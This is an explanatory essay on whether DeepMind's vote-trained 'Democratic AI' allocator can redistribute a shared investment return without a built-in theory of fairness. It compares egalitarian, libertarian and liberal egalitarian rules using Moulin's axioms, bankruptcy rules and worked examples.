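# Can an AI system learn how to redistribute without being given a theory of fairness?

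## The problem of dividing a shared return

When people pool money in an investment and it pays off, they need a rule for splitting the proceeds. An equal split is simple, but it gives the same amount to someone who put in a lot and someone who put in nothing. A split in proportion to contributions avoids this problem, but it ignores how much each person had to begin with. If one investor puts in 4 of their 10 coins and another puts in all 4 of theirs, both get the same amount back, which is not obviously fair.

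Philosophers and economists have long argued over larger versions of this question, such as how to set taxes. More recently, AI researchers have built systems that devise the rules for redistribution. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a system to divide money in ways that players of a small investment game would vote for. They argue that this spares AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from choosing an objective for the problem. If they are right, a machine can learn how to redistribute without first being given a theory of fairness.

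A mechanism is a rule that sets what each person receives, based on what people do or report. In mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies such rules, a "social planner" looks for rules that produce a desired outcome, knowing that people will respond strategically. A learned allocator is a mechanism whose rule comes from training an AI system rather than being written by hand. The objective is the quantity that training maximizes, such as votes won or total income. A fairness principle is a general claim about which division of a good is just, for example that everyone should get equal shares. A designer can turn a fairness principle into an objective that a computer can calculate, but people can still dispute the principle itself.

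Most of the systems discussed here use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Nobody shows the program the right answer, so whoever defines the score decides what counts as success.

In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this research, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) say it is largely at the proof-of-concept stage and report that practitioners do not consider the resulting mechanisms ready for real-world use. Auction theory also uses "redistribution" for a different problem, returning the payments a mechanism has collected to the participants who made them, as in *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022).

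### The investment game

Koster and colleagues recruited people in the UK and the USA through crowdsourcing platforms and put them into live groups of four. Every player receives an endowment of coins at the start of each round. The "head" player always gets 10, and the three "tail" players all get the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 depending on the group. Chance determines who gets which endowment, and the endowments stay the same for the whole session.

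Each player then decides in private how many whole coins to put into a common project and how many to keep. Kept coins earn nothing. The experimenters multiply the coins in the project by 1.6, and the mechanism, which the players call the referee, divides the resulting fund among the four. The referee cannot add money to the fund or remove any, and it has no power over the coins that players kept. A player's total for the round is the payout from the fund plus the coins the player kept.

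A session has 34 rounds. For the first ten there is no referee, and the fund splits equally. Players then spend ten rounds under one referee and ten under a rival, and have to learn each referee's rule from their payouts. They then vote between the two. Each referee's chance of returning for the last four rounds equals its share of the group's votes, so nobody gains by voting against their real preference. The coins convert into a cash bonus, which gives players a reason to care how many they earn.

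### One round under three rules

Suppose four players have endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) explains why this case is hard for a referee. The head player, who has 10, can contribute the most to the project, but the three tail players together have the most votes.

For example, suppose Ana, the head player, puts in 5 coins, Ben 4, Cleo 2 and Dan none. The multiplier turns these 11 coins into a fund of 17.6. Koster and colleagues compare their learned allocator with three rules that people have proposed for dividing such a fund.

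To write the rules down, let $c_i$ be the contribution of player $i$, $e_i$ the endowment, $C$ the sum of all contributions, and $r = 1.6$ the multiplier, so that the fund is $rC$. Let $\rho_i = c_i/e_i$ be the fraction of the endowment that player $i$ contributes, and $P$ the sum of those fractions. The payout $y_i$ is then:

- strict egalitarian rule: $y_i = rC/4$, an equal share of the fund for everyone;
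- libertarian rule: $y_i = rC \times c_i/C = r c_i$, a share in proportion to coins contributed;
- liberal egalitarian rule: $y_i = rC \times \rho_i/P$, a share in proportion to the fraction of the endowment contributed.

In the example the fractions are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. They sum to 2, so Ben, whose fraction is 1, gets half the fund under the liberal egalitarian rule.

| Player | Endowment | Contribution | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
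|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Cleo | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Dan | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Koster and colleagues also fold the three rules into a single formula with two dials, $w$ and $v$:

$$y_i = v\, r\frac{C}{P}\,[w\rho_i + (1-w)\rho_{-i}] + (1-v)\, r\,[w c_i + (1-w)c_{-i}]$$

Here $c_{-i}$ and $\rho_{-i}$ are the averages over the other three players. The parameter $w$ sets how much a player's own contribution counts relative to the other players' contributions, and $v$ sets how far contributions are measured as fractions of the endowment rather than in coins. The formula gives the libertarian rule when $w = 1$ and $v = 0$, and the liberal egalitarian rule when $w = 1$ and $v = 1$. When $w = 1/4$, it gives the strict egalitarian rule, under which everyone gets the same amount whatever $v$ is. Intermediate settings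 blend these rules. For example, at $w = 1$ and $v = 1/2$, the four players would get 6.2, 7.6, 3.8 and 0.

In the game, players see what the referee pays and change what they put in, so the fund is no longer the fixed pot assumed so far. Under the strict egalitarian rule, an extra coin adds 1.6 to the fund, but only 0.4 of that comes back to the person who gave it. Giving therefore helps the group but leaves the giver worse off, which economists call a social dilemma. Under the libertarian rule, the giver gets the whole 1.6. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the return depends on who gives the coin. In the round above, one more coin from Cleo would raise her payout by 2.0, while one more from Ana would raise hers by about 1.09, barely more than the coin she gave. If the three tail players gave everything they had, Ana would lose on any amount she put in.

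Real players behaved roughly as this arithmetic predicts. In an experiment with 756 people, Koster and colleagues found that contributions fell over the ten rounds under equal division, while the head player's contributions rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat, which left less money to share. The data on equal division all came from the opening block, when players were new to the game, but the researchers report a nearly identical pattern in a later experiment that did balance the order of the referees.

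A simulation with quite different assumptions produced similar results. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) placed simulated individuals in a network of overlapping local funds. Equal division drove cooperation to nearly zero. Proportional division kept it at about 50%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65 (on this measure of inequality, 0 means that everyone has the same). A learned allocator brought cooperation close to 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. The simulated individuals follow a formula and cannot contribute once their resources fall below a minimum, so the exact figures are weak evidence about people. But the results suggest that the weaknesses of the two simple rules are not specific to DeepMind's four-player game.

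Training has an obvious use in predicting how people will respond to a rule. That is a question of fact, often too messy to work out with pen and paper, and a system with enough data may answer it better than a theorist can. But whether Ben ought to get 6.4 or 8.8 does not look like a question of fact.

### What each rule counts as luck

The three rules differ on which facts about a player should affect the payout. Koster and colleagues connect the libertarian rule with the philosopher Robert Nozick and the liberal egalitarian rule with Ronald Dworkin. Libertarians and liberal egalitarians disagree largely about luck.

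The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* covers the philosophical debate about luck and just distribution. John Rawls described each person's starting point in life as the outcome of a social and a natural lottery, which nobody can deserve to win. Dworkin later argued that differences in wealth that come from genetic luck are unfair, but that a just scheme should leave room for differences in ambition. G. A. Cohen wrote that "the fundamental distinction for an egalitarian is between choice and luck". Nozick accepted that luck may determine what people are entitled to, but denied that this weakens their entitlement.

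Ana got her 10 coins by luck, in a random draw. The liberal egalitarian rule corrects for that luck by holding players responsible only for the fraction of their coins they chose to give, so Ana and Cleo, who each gave half, both get 4.4. The libertarian rule credits players with their whole contribution, including the part that Ana could afford only because of the draw. If everyone gave everything, the players would get 16, 6.4, 6.4 and 6.4, which is the original inequality scaled up. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally regardless of what players gave, so Dan gets as much as Ben.

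That last rule divides the fund equally but ignores the coins that players kept, so it is less egalitarian than it sounds. With those coins included, the totals for the round are 9.4 for Ana, 4.4 for Ben, 6.4 for Cleo and 8.4 for Dan. Ben finishes last even though he gave all he had. Someone who thinks it unjust for some people to end up worse off than others would want the referee to equalise the totals. In this round, it could do so with payouts of 2.15, 7.15, 5.15 and 3.15, which would leave everyone with 7.15. No setting of $w$ and $v$ produces those payouts, because $w$ has to be below 1/4 to pay Ana less than Cleo, and then Ben gets less than Dan. So even a continuous family of rules that includes recognisable political positions leaves out a fairly natural one.

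Choice and luck are also easier to separate in the game than elsewhere, because the experimenters know exactly which coins came from the draw. Outside the laboratory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person's effort may be inseparable from their talent, which would leave no pure effort to reward. This problem appears to a small degree even in the experiment. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, head players contributed less when the tail players had smaller endowments, so the fraction that the rule treats as a player's own doing varied with the draw.

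### Three ways to encode a theory

A learned allocator may encode a theory of fairness in at least three senses, and it can do so in one sense but not another.

An objective encodes a theory of fairness when the theory is part of the quantity that training maximises. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a tax-setting system trained to maximise total income multiplied by a measure of equality. That formula shows that its designers valued both and decided how to trade them off. The objective "win as many votes as possible" includes neither income nor equality, although majority rule is arguably a view about whose preferences should prevail.

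Design choices can imply a theory of fairness that is not stated in the objective. If a referee network received each round's contributions (5, 4, 2 and 0) but not the endowments, it would have no way to determine whether Ana's 5 coins were half of what she had or all of it. It could not apply the liberal egalitarian rule, however many votes that rule would win. DeepMind's network received the endowments, the contributions and the ratio of contribution to endowment, which is the quantity the liberal egalitarian rule depends on. A network need not use every number it receives, but people's choice of which numbers to supply makes some rules easier to find than others.

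A system encodes a theory in its behaviour when its finished rule pays out as the theory would, whether or not anyone intended it. Checking this means comparing payouts over many different rounds, because a single case can mislead. In the round above, Ana and Cleo get 4.4 under both egalitarian rules, and only Ben's and Dan's payouts differ. Koster and colleagues describe the rule their system learned, the Human Centered Redistribution Mechanism (HCRM), as broadly liberal egalitarian, except that it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their endowment.

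Whether a system has learned to redistribute without a theory of fairness may therefore depend on what "without a theory" means. A designer could truthfully report that the objective contains no fairness principle, even if the choice of inputs favoured one and a philosopher could recognise one in the payouts.

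## How social choice theory compares equal and proportional division

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that if the unjust is unequal, the just must be equal. He also identified the just with "the proportional", and wrote that someone who acts unjustly ends up with too much of what is good while the victim ends up with too little. A just division can be both equal and proportional because he meant equality between ratios. Each person's share must bear the same ratio to whatever entitles them to it. His contemporaries agreed that this was merit of some kind, but democrats took merit to be free citizenship, oligarchs wealth, and aristocrats excellence.

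All three rules of the investment game fit the formula. Let $d_i$ be the quantity that entitles player $i$ to a share. Each rule pays $y_i = k\,d_i$, with the same $k$ for all four players, so the rules differ only in their choice of $d_i$. In the round with Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, they work out as follows:

- strict egalitarian rule: $d_i = 1$, and everyone gets 4.4 coins per person;
- libertarian rule: $d_i = c_i$, and everyone gets 1.6 coins per coin contributed;
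- liberal egalitarian rule: $d_i = \rho_i$, and everyone gets 8.8 coins per whole endowment contributed.

Calling only some of these rules egalitarian is therefore a little misleading. The economist Amartya Sen put the point as a question in the title of his 1979 Stanford lecture, *Equality of What?* According to a London Review of Books review of his later work, even libertarians believe in an equal right to exert oneself in the market and not to be taxed.

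Aristotle's formula doesn't rule out much, though. A referee who paid players in proportion to their height would also satisfy it, because the ratio of pay to height would be the same for every player. The formula provides the form a justification should take, and all the disagreement is about what to put in the denominator.

Some answers to Sen's question are not about the payout at all but about what people end up with, such as equalising the four players' totals for the round. Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter (2022), in *Constrained welfare egalitarianism in surplus-sharing problems*, call this the equal welfare rule. If $x_i$ is what person $i$ already has, $t$ is the amount to divide and $n$ is the number of people, the rule pays

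$$f_i = \frac{\sum_j x_j + t}{n} - x_i.$$

In the game, $x_i$ is the number of coins a player kept. The rule gives players a small reason to contribute, since each extra coin in the project raises the group's total by 0.6 and everyone's final holding by 0.15. But it sometimes requires a negative payout. If Ana kept all 10 of her coins while the other three gave everything, she would owe 2.7 coins, and the referee has no power to collect them. The constrained version of the rule takes nothing from anyone and raises the poorest players first until the money runs out. Here it would pay Ana nothing and the others 6.4 each. Ana would then do best by keeping all 10 coins, because contributing them all would leave her with only 8.8.

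### Moulin's axioms for sharing a surplus

Social choice theory studies how to turn individuals' interests or opinions into a group decision. Theorists often write down properties that a good rule should have in every case, called axioms, and then prove which rules have all of them, instead of asking directly which division is fair. In *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, Moulin (2002) traces the axiomatic approach to sharing joint costs and products to a 1953 contribution by Lloyd Shapley.

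The economist Hervé Moulin published the central results on equal and proportional division in 1987. They concern a joint venture that earns more than its members gave up to take part. *Equal versus proportional sharing* (Moulin, 1988) gives the example of an orchestra that plays a single concert. The only thing we know about each musician is their opportunity cost, which is what they could have earned elsewhere.

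Suppose three musicians with opportunity costs of 100, 200 and 300 give a concert that brings in 1,200. After each musician recovers their opportunity cost, a surplus of 600 remains. Equal sharing gives each musician 200 of the surplus, while proportional sharing gives them 100, 200 and 300.

Let $c$ be the list of opportunity costs, $E$ the surplus, and $f_i(c,E)$ the share of person $i$. Moulin used four main axioms:

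- no advantageous reallocation: a group cannot change its joint share by shifting opportunity costs among its members. If $\sum_{i \in S} c'_i = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$ and nobody outside the group $S$ changes, then $\sum_{i \in S} f_i(c',E) = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(c,E)$;
- separability: the way a group's joint share divides among its members depends only on the size of that joint share and on the members' own costs. If $c'_i = c_i$ for everyone in $S$ and $\sum_{i \in S} f_i(c',E') = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(c,E)$, then $f_i(c',E') = f_i(c,E)$ for everyone in $S$;
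- additivity: dividing a surplus in two instalments gives the same result as dividing it all at once, so that $f(c,E+E') = f(c,E) + f(c,E')$;
- path independence: the same holds when each person's first instalment counts towards that person's standing in the second division, so that $f(c,E+E') = f(c,E) + f(c+f(c,E),\,E')$.

Moulin also assumed some basic conditions, for example that the shares add up to the surplus. Under these conditions, any three of the four axioms rule out everything except equal sharing and proportional sharing. Any two axioms allow an infinite family of compromises, and each pair gives a different family.

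The family that satisfies no advantageous reallocation and additivity is especially simple. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, prove under somewhat weaker assumptions than Moulin's that it contains exactly the mixtures

$$f_i(c,E) = \alpha\,\frac{E}{n} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,E, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the part of the surplus that the group shares equally.

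DeepMind's formula with the dials $w$ and $v$ contains this family. When $v = 0$, contributions are counted in coins and the formula reduces to the mixture above with $\alpha = 4(1-w)/3$. Raising $w$ from 1/4 to 1 moves the division from equal to proportional through all of Moulin's compromises. One of them, at $w \approx 0.72$, returns everyone's coins and splits only the profit equally. In the worked round, the players would get 6.65, 5.65, 3.65 and 1.65. This rule is the closest match to equal sharing in the orchestra, where the musicians recover their costs first. The game's strict egalitarian rule redistributes more, because it also divides the coins that people put in.

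Path independence eliminates every rule between equal and proportional division. In the orchestra example with $\alpha = 1/2$, the three musicians get 150, 200 and 250 from a surplus of 600. If the money arrives in two payments of 300, the first gives them 75, 100 and 125, raising their standings to 175, 300 and 425. These are relatively closer together than the original 100, 200 and 300, so the second payment divides more evenly, into about 79, 100 and 121. The first musician ends up with 154 instead of 150 and so has a reason to ask for instalments. Equal and proportional division avoid this problem because equal shares don't depend on the standings, and proportional shares leave the ratios between standings unchanged.

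Pfingsten (1998), in *Cheating by groups and cheating over time in surplus sharing problems*, shows that it is easier to prevent groups from cheating through side deals than to prevent a single person from cheating over time through instalments. But whether a rule needs to be path independent depends on the setting. In the investment game, endowments reset every round and a payout never counts as a later contribution, so mixtures of equal and proportional division do no obvious harm.

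### Why so few rules survive

The axiom on reallocation is the most important one in the proof by Ju and colleagues. Suppose all the musicians except the first shift their opportunity costs among themselves. By the axiom, their joint share stays the same. The surplus also stays the same, so the first musician's share cannot change. That share can therefore depend only on the first musician's own cost, the total of all the costs, and the size of the surplus.

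Next, suppose one musician has a cost of $x$, another has a cost of $y$, and the first transfers all of $x$ to the second. Their joint share has to stay the same, so the amount that a cost of $x$ adds to a share, plus the amount that a cost of $y$ adds, must equal the amount that a cost of $x+y$ adds. Leaving aside some highly irregular functions, only a straight line through the origin has this property. Each person's share must then be a lump sum plus a constant amount for every unit of cost.

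The argument needs at least three people. With only two, their joint share is always the whole surplus, so no shift between them can change it, and every rule satisfies the axiom.

Both equal sharing, which is all lump sum, and proportional sharing, which has no lump sum, have the required form. One further axiom, which Ju and colleagues call "no award for null", separates them. It requires that $f_i(c,E) = 0$ whenever $c_i = 0$. Anyone who accepts it has to set the lump sums to zero, which leaves only proportional sharing. Anyone who thinks a person with $c_i = 0$ should get something, and also accepts three of Moulin's four axioms, ends up with equal sharing.

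In the game, Dan contributed nothing. Moulin's theorem reduces the choice between the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules to whether Dan should get a share, but it doesn't answer that question. People who would give him one may think that belonging to the group is enough, or that he needs the money, while those who wouldn't may think he is free riding. The axioms don't account for why he contributed nothing.

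### When the claims exceed the money

The orchestra has more than enough to cover everyone's costs, but a bankrupt company is worth less than the total its creditors claim. Economists call dividing that smaller amount a bankruptcy problem or a claims problem, and they call the amount to be divided the estate. Barry O'Neill introduced the problem to the theoretical literature in 1982, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed it in 1985, and William Thomson has surveyed the many papers that followed.

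Take an estate of 200 and claims of 100, 200 and 300. These numbers come from the Talmud, which discusses a man who dies owing these sums to his three wives. Four rules dominate the literature:

- the proportional rule pays everyone the same fraction of their claim, here one third;
- the equal awards rule pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed, so that $f_i = \min(\lambda, c_i)$ for whatever $\lambda$ uses up the estate;
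- the equal losses rule makes everyone fall short of their claim by the same amount, except that nobody gets less than zero, so that $f_i = \max(c_i - \lambda, 0)$;
- the Talmud rule applies equal awards to half of each claim when the estate is less than half of all the claims together, and above that point it shares out the losses equally, with nobody losing more than half their claim.

In the example, the claims total 600, so the creditors must lose 400 between them. An equal loss of 133.3 each would be more than the smallest claim. The equal losses rule therefore pays the creditor with that claim 0 and reduces each of the other two claims by 150. The Talmud rule here caps each payment at half the claim, so the caps are 50, 100 and 150. An equal split would give each creditor 66.7, which is above the smallest cap, so the smallest creditor gets 50 and the other two split the remaining 150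 equally.

The Talmud rule is easier to understand when the creditors are considered in pairs. The first two get 125 between them. The creditor with a claim of 100 implicitly concedes the remaining 25 to the other, who claims the full 125. They split the disputed 100 equally, which gives 50 and 75. The same reasoning works for any two of the three.

Under all four rules, people with equal claims receive equal amounts, the whole estate is divided, and anyone without a claim gets nothing. Equal awards therefore favours equality without giving anything to people like Dan.

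The rules also take the claims as given, which matters when we apply them to the investment game. Suppose each player's claim is what their own coins earned, so that Ana's 5 coins give her a claim of 8. The four claims then add up to 17.6, the whole fund, so the fund can pay every claim in full and all four rules give the libertarian payouts. Someone who thinks Ben has a claim to more than 6.4 has to reject this definition of a claim, and the theorems about dividing the estate don't help with that.

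The game is also unusual because we can tell what each person's contribution earned. Every coin earns 1.6 whatever the other players do. Moulin points out in a discussion of distributive justice that it is easy to separate what one person's labour produces from what another's produces only when neither affects the other's work. People who fish in the same lake affect each other's work, and so do partners when one brings capital and the other skill.

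### Merging and splitting claims

Suppose the creditor with a claim of 300 registers it under three names, with 100 for each. The estate is still 200 and the claims still add up to 600. Under equal awards, each of the five names now gets 40, so this creditor collects 120 instead of 66.7. Under other rules, creditors gain by merging claims instead. Under equal losses, the two smaller creditors can double their joint payout from 50 to 100 by merging their claims into a single claim of 300.

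| Rule | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 | Third creditor after splitting in three | First two creditors after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 100 (no change) | 100 (no change) |
| Equal awards | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 120 (up from 66.7) | 100 (down from 133.3) |
| Equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 | 60 (down from 150) | 100 (up from 50) |
| Talmud | 50 | 75 | 75 | 120 (up from 75) | 100 (down from 125) |

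Only the proportional rule gives the same total no matter how many names a claim is divided among, because it gives a fixed amount per unit of claim.

Ju and colleagues call this property merging-splitting-proofness. In symbols, if person $i$ takes over all the claims of a group $S$, so that $c'_i = \sum_{j \in S} c_j$, then

$$f_i(c'_i, c_{N \setminus S}, E) = \sum_{j \in S} f_j(c,E),$$

where $N \setminus S$ means everyone outside the group. O'Neill introduced the axiom and used it to single out the proportional rule, and later authors showed that several of his other assumptions were unnecessary. In the version by Ju and colleagues, a rule is proportional if and only if it meets three conditions. Nobody can gain or lose when two claims merge or one claim splits in two. The payouts add up to the estate. And at least one person's payout stays above some floor or below some ceiling over some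 range of claims, which any rule that forbids negative payouts does automatically. The theorem also assumes that there are at least three potential claimants, that each claim is a single number, and that the rule covers every way of spreading the same total of claims over any group of them.

Equal division among everyone who comes forward, whatever their claims, fails this test even though it satisfies the no advantageous reallocation condition. If the number of people is fixed, shifting claims among them changes nothing, because payouts don't depend on claims. But a person who splits their claim across two names gets two shares. Ju and colleagues prove that resistance to merging and splitting is equivalent to resistance to reallocation plus two conditions, that people with no claim get nothing and that their presence doesn't affect anyone else's payout.

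### The same test in the investment game

The liberal egalitarian rule also fails. In the worked round, Ana's fraction of 0.5, out of a total of 2, gives her a quarter of the fund. Suppose she played through two accounts, each with an endowment of 5 coins and a contribution of 2.5. (With whole coins, she could give 3 out of 6 and 2 out of 4.) Each account has a fraction of 0.5, so the fractions now add up to 2.5 and Ana gets 40% of the fund. Her payout rises from 4.4 to 7.04 coins, although she contributes the same amount, and Ben's falls from 8.8 to 7.04.

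Ana could collect much more by splitting her 10 coins across six accounts. Five would each hold one coin and contribute it, and the sixth would hold the other 5 coins and contribute nothing. Her fractions would then add up to 5, and she would collect 77% of the fund, or 13.5 of the 17.6 coins, even though the rule is meant to compensate for her larger endowment.

Ana can also gain without false accounts by making a deal with Dan. She could contribute only 1 coin, have Dan contribute all 4 of his, and pay him back afterwards. They still put in 5 coins between them, but their combined fraction rises from 0.5 to 1.1 and their joint payout rises from 4.4 to about 7.4. A coin counts for two and a half times as much when Dan contributes it, because Ana's endowment is two and a half times as large as his.

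DeepMind's HCRM is broadly liberal egalitarian, so it probably has the same weakness. The weakness would not have shown up in training or in the votes, because every player had exactly one place in the game and contributed in private. A system that learns from how people respond to a rule can only learn from responses that were possible during training.

The theorems by Ju and colleagues also cover cases in which each person has several characteristics, so we can apply them to the coins a player contributed and the coins the player kept. Suppose a rule for groups of three or more meets four conditions: it resists reallocation, pays out the whole fund, never pays a negative amount, and gives nothing to someone with no coins at all. The rule must then divide one part of the fund in proportion to coins contributed and the rest in proportion to coins kept. If Ana and Ben both contribute 4 coins,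 Ana can never get less than Ben, since she has also kept 6. A rule that pays Ben more for the same 4 coins, to compensate for his smaller endowment, therefore has to violate at least one of the four conditions.

The equal welfare rule resists reallocation while favouring players with smaller endowments. It pays everyone a lump sum minus the coins they kept, so Ana and Dan cannot raise their joint payout by shifting coins between them. However, it sometimes requires negative payouts, and it gives money to people who have no coins. It would also reward false accounts, since each one would bring another lump sum.

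Taxes show the same pattern. If the tax rate rises with income, two people can often lower their joint bill by moving income from the richer to the poorer. Ju and colleagues find that, in groups of three or more, only a flat tax combined with lump-sum payments prevents this, if all the income goes back to the group, nobody ends up with a negative amount, and nobody gains by giving income away. With incomes of 10, 4, 4 and 4, for example, a 50% tax and an equal lump sum of 2.75 would leave people with 7.75, 4.75, 4.75 and 4.75. So a rule can resist reallocation and still redistribute a good deal, provided that the authorities can stop people from collecting the lump sum twice.

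### Is resistance to splitting a matter of fairness?

If merging-splitting-proofness is a precaution against fraud, as it seems to be, its importance depends on how easy fraud is. It matters more on an online platform where anyone can open a new account than in a laboratory that can give each person one seat or a tax office that can check identities.

But the axiom also applies when there is no fraud. Suppose three creditors have genuine claims of 100 each and a fourth has a claim of 300. A rule that uses only the claims must pay the same amounts whether the three names belong to three people or to one person using false names. To ensure that no one gains by using false names, it must pay three real people no more in total than it pays the creditor claiming 300. Ju and colleagues discuss an axiom that makes this explicit, called equal treatment of equal groups, which requires that any two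 groups with the same total claims get the same total payout. Again, only the proportional rule satisfies this axiom together with some basic conditions and consistency, which requires that when some people take their payouts and leave, the rule still divides what remains in the same way.

A strict egalitarian has good reason to reject this axiom, because they believe that people are entitled to a share because they are people, and that three people should count for more than one. The axiom makes the number of people irrelevant, which is close to assuming that proportional division is right.

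There is further evidence that the theorem has little to do with justice as such. Ju and colleagues point out that if you replace the people with possible states of the world and the money with probability, the same conditions single out Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. A 30% chance of rain, for example, should not change because a forecaster lists light rain and heavy rain separately. This is compelling for weather because states of the world have no needs and their number doesn't matter, but people's needs and number may both matter.

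### Who ranks the axioms

The theorems are most useful for showing the drawbacks of each rule. The libertarian rule is safe from false accounts, but it gives nothing to people who could not contribute. The liberal egalitarian rule requires someone to verify who owns which endowment, and the strict egalitarian rule requires someone to count the participants. A designer who looked only at average payouts could easily miss these drawbacks.

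Choosing a division rule requires ranking the axioms. Path independence, for example, supports different rules depending on which axioms it is combined with. Moulin used it to derive equal and proportional sharing, while Calleja and colleagues use it to derive the constrained equal welfare rule. They show that this is the only path-independent rule that distributes the whole surplus, leaves nobody worse off, and gives nothing to someone who is ahead of another person by at least the whole surplus. Their proof is as sound as Moulin's, but whether it is a reason to adopt the rule depends on how much priority people with less should have.

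A defender of the axiomatic approach can reply that some axioms are so widely accepted that nobody needs to rank them. Hardly anyone thinks a referee should pay two players different amounts because of their names, or throw away part of the fund. Such axioms exclude many bad rules, including some that a badly trained network might produce. A programmer could build them into a learned allocator or test for them afterwards without taking sides between Nozick and Dworkin.

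The strict egalitarian, libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules all pass these tests, and so does the equal welfare rule when it requires no negative payouts. The most widely accepted axioms do the least to distinguish between the serious candidates. Even "treat equals equally" requires deciding who counts as equal. Ana and Cleo are equals if we compare the fraction they gave, but not if we compare the number of coins.

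The defender can still fairly point out that proportional division follows from combining a few conditions that many people would accept one at a time, so anyone who rejects it has to say which condition they would drop. A strict egalitarian would drop the condition that people who contribute nothing get nothing, and a liberal egalitarian would drop resistance to reallocation. Both positions are reasonable, and they are easier to argue about than whether 6.4 or 8.8 coins is the right amount for Ben.

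## The view that votes can stand in for a theory of fairness

Axioms can show the faults of each division rule, but someone still has to decide which faults matter most. One proposal is to leave that decision to the people who will live under the rule. Koster and colleagues published the founding result for this view in July 2022 and called their method "Democratic AI". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

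1. People disagree about which division of a shared return is fair, and political scientists and economists haven't settled the question for them.
2. If AI researchers choose a system's values, the system may end up serving the researchers' own preferences, and researchers may be biased or unrepresentative.
3. Societies already accept majority voting as a way to settle disagreements.
4. An AI system can learn to design rules that win votes.
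5. So researchers should train the system to win votes instead of giving it a fairness principle.

Koster and colleagues say this relieves researchers "of the burden of choosing a domain-specific objective for optimization". Researchers still choose an objective, which is votes, but it isn't domain-specific because they could use the same one to divide water rights or hospital beds. They would have to defend a formula such as income multiplied by equality separately in each field. So Koster and colleagues claim only that the objective doesn't specify how money should be divided.

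One strength of the argument is that voters don't have to agree on their reasons. Ben might vote for a rule because it pays him well, Cleo because it rewards effort, and Ana because it keeps the others contributing. Nobody has to rank these reasons, as a theorist choosing between axioms would. Voters can also pick a rule that no philosopher has proposed, if an AI system can find one. A researcher who wants to overrule the voters has to explain why one researcher's judgement should count for more than theirs.

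### Training on imitated players

Trying out thousands of rules on live groups and counting the votes for each would be far too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues used a four-step cycle to learn from votes.

The researchers first collected about 4,000 datasets of people playing the investment game under many different rules and endowments. They then trained neural networks to imitate those people. Each network stood for one player and predicted how many coins that player would contribute in the next round, given what all four players had contributed and been paid in the current one. The networks had a memory, so they could reproduce slow changes, such as players giving less and less under a referee who doesn't reward them. The virtual players also voted, using a formula that the researchers based on how people had voted in pilot games.

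The third step was to train the referee by reinforcement learning. In each of 10,000 updates, the virtual players played 512 games under the referee in training and 512 under a fixed rival rule. Pairing the games gave 2,048 simulated votes, and the training program adjusted the referee to raise its expected vote total. Because the virtual players responded to their payouts, the referee could learn that a small payout in round 3 shrinks the fund in round 4.

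Finally, the researchers froze the referee and tested it on new people playing for money. The data from such tests can feed back into the first step, and the team went through the cycle more than once before settling on HCRM. (A follow-up method, *HCMD-zero* (2022), repeats a similar cycle from a random starting rule.)

People's votes therefore influenced training only indirectly, through a model of how people vote. This is acceptable because real people voted in the last step. If the virtual players had been poor imitations, a referee trained to win their votes would probably have lost when real people voted.

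### Why majority voting gave a clear answer

Before testing HCRM on people, Koster and colleagues held a tournament among the rules in their two-dial formula, with virtual players as the voters. The liberal egalitarian rule won because no other setting of the dials could beat it. In the preprint, they add that they found no Condorcet cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. When such a cycle exists, it may be that no rule is preferred by a majority to every other rule.

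Majority voting may not produce a clear winner, especially when people are dividing money. Suppose the four players vote directly on how to split 17.6 coins, and one proposal gives Ana nothing, Ben 3, Cleo 6 and Dan 8.6. A rival proposal gives Ana 3, Ben 6, Cleo 8.6 and Dan nothing. Ana, Ben and Cleo all gain, so it wins by three votes to one. Someone can then propose shifting the amounts along by another place, and that proposal also wins by three votes to one. After four such votes, the group is back at the first proposal.

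The tournament avoided this problem because the candidates were general rules that ignored players' names. When three players have the same endowment, such a rule can do little more than shift money between the head player and the other three, which leaves few ways for a cycle to form. The network behind HCRM also had to ignore which seat a player occupied. The researchers imposed this restriction, a widely accepted axiom of social choice theory, before counting any votes.

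### What people voted for

HCRM won a majority of the votes against every rival that Koster and colleagues tested on people:

| Rival | Share of votes for HCRM |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 66.2% |
| Libertarian rule | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated rational players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The first three results come from one experiment. The published paper lists 2,508 participants for it, but the vote counts add up to 3,260. The larger number fits better with the paper's total of 4,776 participants across its first three experiments.

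In the earlier experiment with 756 people, contributions fell under equal division, and the libertarian rule left most players far behind the richest one, which may explain why the simple rules lost. The liberal egalitarian rule was the hardest to beat.

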